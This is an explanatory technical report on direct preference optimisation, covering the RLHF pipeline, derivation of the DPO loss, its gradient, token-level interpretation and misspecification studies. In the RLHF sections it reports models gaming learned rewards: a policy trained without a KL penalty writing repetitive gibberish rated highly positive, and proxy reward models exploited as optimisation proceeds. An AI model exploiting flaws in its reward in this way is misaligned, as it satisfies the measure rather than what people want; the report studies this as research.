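# Direct preference optimisation: training generative models on preferences without a separate reward model

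## The reward-model pipeline that DPO replaces

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model, most often a language model, on comparisons that show which of two answers to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model by trial and error to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using a single loss function. Because DPO takes its objective, its data and most of its vocabulary from RLHF, this report explains RLHF first.

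### The probability of a whole answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these, one factor per token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers.

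If the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the answer's probability is their product, 0.1. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens. The product for 200 tokens at one half each is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number to hold. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The three-token answer's log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39, or −2.30.

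Each extra token can only lower an answer's total log-probability, so a long answer usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality. The difference between two models' log-probabilities for the same answer is more useful. If one model gives an answer a log-probability of −40 and another gives it −50, the first is e¹⁰ times, or about 22,000 times, more likely to produce it. RLHF and DPO both use this difference to measure how far training has changed a model.

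### From demonstrations to a reward model

RLHF for language models has three stages. An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes it in detail.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to raise the log-probability of those answers. This teaches a model to respond in roughly the right manner. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the loss does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking the wrong synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate bad demonstrations as well as good ones.

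The second stage collects people's judgements of the model's outputs. Comparisons proved more reliable than scores out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried scores in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but good labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, over 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l.

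A reward model turns these pairs into scores. It is usually the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training then minimises

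−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the pairs. With the preferred answer ahead by 1 the loss is 0.31; with it behind by 1 the loss is 1.31, so pairs in the wrong order dominate the updates.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. The derivation of DPO depends on this freedom, which OpenAI used only to shift the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

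A reward model can predict a person's preferences almost as well as another person can. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. Reward models can still make systematic errors. Stiennon and colleagues found that one with 6.7 billion parameters was biased towards longer summaries. They had people make small edits that improved summaries, and where the better version was also shorter, human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%.

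### Reinforcement learning under a KL penalty

The third stage needs prompts but no further human labels. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards answers that score well. The goal is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E denotes an average over prompts x from the training set and answers y generated by the current policy. The reward model r stays fixed, as does the reference model π_ref, a copy of the SFT model from which the policy starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in practice, a program sums the token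 log-probabilities of a sampled answer under each model and subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's.

The coefficient β (beta) sets how much the penalty for moving away from the reference model counts against the reward. For example, an answer might have a reward of 2.0 and a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −50 under the reference model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, which leaves a net reward of 1.0. At β = 0.02 the net reward is 1.8, so the penalty does much less to keep the policy near its starting point.

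The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty while rewarding a model for positive sentiment, as rated by a classifier. The model ended up writing strings of disconnected words with "easily" repeated at the end, whatever the prompt. The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive.

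Since an answer is a series of discrete choices, no gradient can flow from the score back through the sampling to the policy's parameters. Hence the reinforcement learning, and usually one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One step, as *OPPO* (2025) outlines it, runs as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores the answers.
3. The reference model supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty.
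4. A fourth network, the value model or critic, estimates what return to expect. The gap between the actual and the expected return is the advantage.
5. The policy raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. PPO clips the update, so that moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one step earns nothing extra.

A training run repeats this hundreds of times or more. The results justified considerable effort, since labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

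### Why the pipeline was hard to run

The first burden is memory. PPO in its simplest common form keeps four models loaded, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. The first two are being trained, while the other two are frozen. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory needed for training at about 18 bytes per parameter, covering weights, gradients and optimiser state, against 2 bytes for a frozen model. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 126 GB in training and 14 GB frozen. Four models of that size need 280 GB before any working memory, while a large A100 graphics processor, a standard choice in 2023, held 80 GB. Teams found workarounds, but these were also something they had to get right. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes loading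 a single base model and representing the other three as small add-on layers.

Sampling also slows training, because every step needs fresh text from the current policy. The policy generates this text one token at a time, and a few long answers can hold up the whole batch. Stiennon and colleagues reported about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model.

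The pipeline is also sensitive to its settings. The 2025 survey lists the KL coefficient, the clipping threshold, reward normalisation, the weight of the critic's loss, sampling temperature, answer length and the number of passes over each batch, all of which interact. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL coefficient, β, but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so they added a controller that adjusted β during training to hit a target KL.

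In the researchers' best-known mishap, a code change accidentally flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model therefore learned to write fluent English that would get the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

### Over-optimisation

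Even with correct code and ample hardware, the pipeline has a deeper problem. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. This leads to over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the policy keeps improving on its training objective or moving further from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges and found that light training against an early reward model improved summaries, but heavier training made them worse. With the heaviest training, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

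Tracing that curve with human judgements would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies alone. Since the gold model could score any answer at almost no cost, they could compare its scores with the proxies' scores as optimisation proceeded.

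The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their peak came later: a better reward model tolerates more optimisation before it misleads. More data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

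The paper illustrates the mechanism with an example from best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers, the selected one was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a description of a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the gold score for this one recovered at much larger n. The rise and fall of the gold score is a pattern in averages.

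Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and adding one had a less expected effect. The policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL but no measurably higher gold score, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. That fits the gibberish experiment, since a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot reach the absurd answers, but it suggests that the penalty limits the damage without making the reward model more trustworthy. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their settings. The gold model was also only a stand-in for human labellers. It shared an architecture with the proxies, and the design could not capture the further gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

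### The arrival of DPO

DPO appeared in May 2023. It keeps the preference pairs, the reference model and the KL-regularised objective, but replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning with one supervised loss. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. In October, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reported a chat model with 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO in two to four hours per run on 16 A100s. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.86 for Meta's RLHF-trained Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion, though GPT-4 had both rated its training data and graded the test. A month later, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the Zephyr settings to Tülu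 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Training stayed stable, and the largest model's win rate on AlpacaEval, also graded by GPT-4, rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, but its score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8.

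## How the DPO loss is derived and what one update does

DPO starts from the objective that PPO maximises, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers knew the exact solution to this objective long before DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite work on robot control from 2007. But the solution contains a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can evaluate. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution so that the sum cancels, leaving a loss that needs only four log-probabilities per preference pair.

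### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and a fixed reward r. The policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

where the average runs over answers y from π. Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the reward can then move inside the other logarithm:

E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)))]

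This has the shape of a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). The match is not yet exact, because those reweighted values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), makes them a proper distribution, π*:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

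The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, so only the first matters. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Xiao and Zhu (2026) derive it the same way in *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

A case with only three possible answers and β = 1 shows the formula at work:

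| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | log(optimal / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.733, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fifth. The resulting policy has an average reward of 0.74 and a KL divergence of 0.19, for a net score of 0.55. The unchanged reference model scores 0.30. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence of 0.69 reduces its net score to 0.31.

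β controls how sharply the policy responds to the rewards. At β = 10 the optimal probabilities are 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, close to where they started. At β = 0.1 answer A takes more than 99.99%.

### From the policy back to the reward

With real answers, Z(x) is out of reach. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴⁰ different answers of 200 tokens, and Z(x) sums over all of them. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

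r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, log Z is 0.55, and adding it to the last column of the table gives back the rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same β · log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β · log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

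The difference between A and B is 0.45 − (−0.55) = 1, which gives a 73% chance that A is preferred, the same as with the original rewards.

This equation describes the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in its place and adjusts the parameters θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That means minimising

−log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

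averaged over the preference pairs. This is the DPO loss. Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, β times the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of an answer. The preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's is the margin, so the loss is simply −log σ(margin). A reward model trains on the same function, but there the scores come from a separate network.

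DPO needs no second stage to find a policy that scores well, because π_θ is already the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. Substituting that reward into the formula for π* turns π_ref · e^(r/β) into π_ref · (π_θ / π_ref), which equals π_θ, and Z equals 1. The KL penalty enters the loss through β and the reference model's log-probabilities, not as a separate term.

### What one update does

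Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows what an update does. Let m stand for the margin. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the policy's two log-probabilities, and the chain rule gives

gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

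A step against this gradient pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the pair pushes. (Anyone checking the algebra should use the main text of the 2023 paper, because the appendix swaps the preferred and rejected terms inside the loss.)

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −41. The policy starts as a copy, so the margin is 0, the loss is log 2 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. After some training, the policy gives the preferred answer −40 and the rejected one −42:

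- The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−40 + 41) = 0.1 and 0.1 × (−42 + 41) = −0.1.
- The margin is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2.
- The loss is −log σ(0.2) = 0.598.
- The weight is σ(−0.2) = 0.45.

The policy is now e², or about seven times, more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one, yet the weight has barely moved. A low β has this effect, as a wider range of margins shows:

| Margin | Loss | Weight | Difference in log-ratios needed at β = 0.1 |
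|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 | −20 |
| −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.55 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50 |

A DPO update gives the most weight to pairs in the wrong order and almost none to pairs with a large positive margin. The margin is β times the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios, which compare each response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. With β at 0.5, a difference of only 4 gives a margin of 2. A higher β therefore makes the weight shrink sooner, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

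"Wrong order" here means wrong relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training has moved the policy to −50 and −42. The margin is now 1.2 and the weight has fallen to 0.23, but the policy is still about 3,000 times more likely to write the rejected answer. A falling loss also doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer has become more likely. In the worked pair, log-probabilities of −45 and −47 would produce the same margin of 0.2 and the same loss, although both answers would be less likely than at the start. A later section deals with this problem.

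The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the DPO weight. On Reddit posts, the resulting model's summaries degenerated into repetitions of the word "when". They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower bound, so an objective that rewards each further drop equally will keep driving it down, whereas DPO's updates shrink as the margin grows.

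In code, the whole loss takes a few lines of PyTorch:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def dpo_loss(policy_w, policy_l, ref_w, ref_l, beta=0.1):
    reward_w = beta * (policy_w - ref_w)   # preferred answers
    reward_l = beta * (policy_l - ref_l)   # rejected answers
    return -F.logsigmoid(reward_w - reward_l).mean()
```

Each input holds one number per pair, the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, leaving out the prompt. Passing in −40, −42, −41 and −41 returns 0.598. One update runs both answers through the policy and the reference model, computes this loss and adjusts the policy, without generating any text. The reference model never changes, so a program can instead compute its log-probabilities once, before training.

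If the two answers begin with the same tokens, those tokens contribute identical terms to both halves of the bracket in the gradient formula, which cancel. Only the tokens from the first difference onwards affect the update.

### Why this form loses no generality

Rafailov and colleagues prove that building the reward from the ratio of two language models loses nothing that could be learned from preference data, even though a separate reward model can output any number. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three answers above are equivalent to rewards of 6, 5 and 4.

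Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every e^(r/β) and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), so the policy's probabilities don't change.

By the theorem, every family of equivalent rewards includes one of the form β · log(π / π_ref), provided β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Subtracting β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any member of the family gives this reward. The rewards 1, 0, −1 and 6, 5, 4 both become 0.45, −0.55, −1.55, as shown in the last column of the first table.

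Each family has at most one reward of this form. If two models π and π′ gave rewards that differed only by f(x), then π′ would equal π · e^(f(x)/β) for every answer. Each model's probabilities must add up to 1, so e^(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

Rafailov and colleagues also apply this analysis to PPO. The term that DPO subtracts, β · log Z(x), does not affect the optimal policy, but leaving it out can make PPO's gradient estimates very noisy. PPO's critic is one remedy, though it can be hard to train. They interpret OpenAI's shift of the reward scores as another, since the human demonstrations give a single-sample estimate of the missing term. DPO's implicit reward already includes the normalisation, so it does not need a separate baseline.

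The theorem shows which rewards the formula can express, but it does not guarantee that training on a finite dataset will find the right one. The next section covers what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail.

### Rankings of more than two answers

Labellers sometimes rank several answers at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. With y₁ ranked first and y_K last, the probability of the ranking is

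P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K | x) = Π_k e^(r(x, y_k)) / (e^(r(x, y_k)) + … + e^(r(x, y_K)))

For the three answers above, A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.49. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Replacing each reward with the expression that contains π* puts a factor of Z(x)^β in the top and bottom of every fraction, where it cancels. The ranking version of the DPO loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the product of these fractions, with implicit rewards in place of r. It treats a ranking of nine answers as one observation made up of eight choices. If the ranking is split into 36 pairs instead, the pairwise loss counts each pair as if it were a separate judgement.

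*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ranking losses that appeared at about the same time as DPO, RRHF and PRO. Both divide each answer's log-probability by its length and use no reference model, so the derivation from the KL-regularised objective does not apply to them.

### Reading the loss token by token

The derivation so far treats a whole answer as a single choice, but a language model writes one token at a time, and PPO assigns credit to each token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that a token-level derivation leads to the same loss.

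Let s be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, a the next token, and s′ the text after adding it. Each token may earn a reward r(s, a). V*(s) is the value of a partial answer: the most that the policy can expect to collect from there on, in rewards minus KL penalties. Q*(s, a) is the corresponding quantity after choosing token a. For the optimal policy,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · log π_ref(a | s) + V*(s′)

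V*(s) = β · log Σ_a e^(Q*(s, a)/β)

π*(a | s) = e^((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β)

with V* equal to zero once the answer is complete. The first line is a Bellman equation, the standard link in reinforcement learning between the value of a choice now and the value of what follows. The last line is a softmax, the function with which a language model turns its raw outputs, or logits, into probabilities. Any language model's logits, multiplied by β, are therefore the Q-values of some reward.

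Combining the first and last lines gives

β · log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

A token's log-ratio thus measures the token's own reward plus the change in value it causes. Summing over an answer cancels the intermediate values, and the only value that remains is the prompt's, before any answer tokens are added. That value is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out of the comparison, as Z(x) did.

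A small example shows how credit is assigned to each token. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each H or T, and the reference model gives each option a 50% chance. HH has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and β = 1. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio for HH is 0.26 on the first token and 0.38 on the second. The first H gets credit before the reward is earned because it keeps HH possible. If the first token is T, its log-ratio is −0.36, and the second token's is 0 whether it is H or T.

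Under this reading, more reward functions count as equivalent than before. Adding any function of the next state to each token's reward and subtracting the same function of the current state changes the token rewards but not the optimal policy or the preferences. Preference data therefore cannot be used to determine the true reward for each token.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a related result that does not depend on the DPO loss in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. If a reward is the log-ratio of two language models, the partial sum up to any token equals β · log E[e^(r/β)], where the expectation is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. This value lies between the average and the maximum of the final rewards. They used it to score individual steps in mathematical solutions after training only on whether whole solutions were correct. Their models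 selected better solutions than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations and needed about 39 times the computation. However, the result is an identity about the learned reward, so the step scores can be no better than that reward is on the possible endings of the unfinished answer.

The token-level view also predicts that searching for a DPO model's most probable answer works like searching for a high-reward one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over one beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they attribute to over-optimisation of the learned reward.

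It is less certain whether a trained model's token scores pick out the right tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The DPO model's token rewards singled out the planted errors and changed little elsewhere. They described the result as qualitative and said it called for a larger study. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar illustration with a weaker result, in which DPO marked down some wrong tokens but otherwise gave nearly uniform rewards across the answer.

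Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, cite earlier work in which punctuation and line breaks received disproportionate weight. During a training run, they found that the tokens with the largest rewards early on often did not have the largest rewards at the end, and they suggest that the noise occurs early in training. They then weighted the tokens in the loss using these changing rewards and the reference model's uncertainty. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

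Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more basic explanation in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. The loss constrains only the total for each answer, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit equally well. Correct totals for every possible answer would determine each token's log-ratio, because the probabilities of whole answers determine those of the tokens, but a dataset usually contains only a few answers per prompt. Using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they compared a DPO-trained reward with one trained to predict, after every token, whether the solution would end up correct. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in mathematical reasoning, the DPO reward had an F1 score of 27.8 and their reward scored 39.1. The gap was much smaller when the task was to choose the best of several complete solutions, with accuracies of 25.1% for the DPO reward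 and 28.1% for theirs.

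## When DPO and reward-model training give different answers

The derivation in the previous section shows that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy, but only under conditions that real training runs don't fully meet. The policy must be able to represent any distribution over answers. The comparisons must determine the reward of every answer the policy might write, and training must find the exact minimum of the loss. Preferences must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, but both methods assume this, and the section on loss functions discusses it. The studies below examine what happens when the other conditions fail, and whether DPO also needs a good reference model.

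### A policy that cannot express every distribution

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible answers, so it can't set each answer's probability independently. An update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The implicit rewards have the same limitation because they are log-ratios of those probabilities. The model therefore usually can't express the true reward exactly, which statisticians call misspecification.

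Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out where DPO ends up in that case. Suppose people compare answers y and y′ n(y, y′) times. Let p* be the true chance that they prefer y, and p_θ the chance that the policy's implicit reward predicts. With unlimited labels, DPO minimises

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p*(y, y′) ‖ p_θ(y, y′))

over all the pairs compared. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible ones. If the true reward is in that set, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise some pairs must be wrong, and the counts decide which ones.

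Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each answer starts with a probability of one third and the mean reward is 2.00. Raising θ favours answer 1 at the expense of answer 2, which has the highest reward.

Answer 1's implicit reward exceeds answer 3's by βθ. The true difference is 1, so if people compare only those two answers, DPO sets βθ = 1. At β = 10, that gives θ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33 for answers 1, 2 and 3. The mean reward falls to 1.97. DPO fits every comparison perfectly but makes the best answer less likely than it was before training.

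RLHF with the true reward moves θ the other way. For small changes, its solution is θ = (r₁ − r₂) / 2β, which is −0.05. The table shows this solution alongside DPO's for different sets of comparisons. The last column subtracts the KL penalty, giving the quantity both methods are meant to maximise.

| Method and comparisons, β = 10 | θ | Mean reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
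| DPO, only 1 against 3 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| DPO, only 2 against 3 | −0.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| DPO, only 1 against 2 | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.04 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

The comparison in the second row is not quite fair to DPO. RLHF's result depends on the gap in reward between answers 1 and 2, which a reward model could not learn from comparisons of answers 1 and 3 alone, but Gopalan and colleagues assume that RLHF has learnt the true reward. Their simulation avoids this problem by including every pair, with 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of each other pair. DPO still moved the wrong way, to θ = 0.40, and the mean reward fell to 1.90. (The larger values of θ in the simulation are consistent with β = 1.) With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached θ = −0.43 and a mean reward of 2.17.

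Neither more labels in the same proportions nor a better optimiser would help, since the result already assumes unlimited labels and an exact minimum. But the proof that DPO can fail this way relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only for large β, when the policy stays near the reference model. The proof also does not establish how much the problem matters for large networks. A model with billions of parameters may be able to fit tens of thousands of comparisons almost perfectly. The harm would then come from how training changes answers outside the dataset, as with answer 2 in the table's second row.

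### AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an extra trainable number, δ, which is added to its implicit reward:

−log σ(margin + δ_w − δ_l)

Left unconstrained, these numbers could explain all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

E[δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y | x)] = 0

where the average is over the reference model's own answers. The constraint comes from RLHF. Near the reference model, RLHF's update depends on the reward only through the same average, with r in place of δ. Any δ that satisfies the constraint therefore changes the reward without changing the policy that RLHF would choose.

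In the three-answer example, the gradients at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint reduces to δ₁ = δ₂. The comparison of answers 1 and 2 then depends on θ alone and requires 2βθ = −1, or θ = −0.05 at β = 10. The comparison of answers 1 and 3 requires βθ + δ₁ − δ₃ = 1, which δ₁ − δ₃ = 1.5 satisfies. All three comparisons now fit, so their relative frequencies no longer matter. However, the data must include a comparison involving answer 2. If they cover only answers 1 and 3, δ can compensate for any value of θ, so AuxDPO cannot determine the right one.

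In the simulation with lopsided counts, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and a mean reward of 2.20. This is the solution the linear approximation gives for β = 1. The exact RLHF optimum is close to −1, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about halfway when β is small.

For real models the constraint is too large to enforce exactly, so the program penalises violations within each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset, and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as law and chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. DPO made the model worse at biology, history and law, while AuxDPO improved all three. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap.

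They also measured how often models scored the correct or preferred answer above a rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO on all three models, although IPO, another preference loss, did better in one setting. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was also large when they trained only a small part of the network, as the theory would predict. But they did not train an RLHF model for comparison, so the tests can't confirm that AuxDPO ends up closer to RLHF's answer than DPO does. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of their eight processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

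### A weak policy or a weak reward model

RLHF has a misspecification problem of its own, because its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the methods under unlimited data and exact optimisation:

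| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either can win |

If the policy is too weak but the reward model is good, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO fits preferences with the same weak policy and may not find that best policy. Online DPO, which collects comparisons of fresh answers from the current policy, cannot always close this gap. If the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises the wrong target, but DPO does not use that model. When both are too weak and can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both.

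Small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) matched the table. Shi and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and compared RLHF with online DPO. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, while online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of RLHF's reward model.

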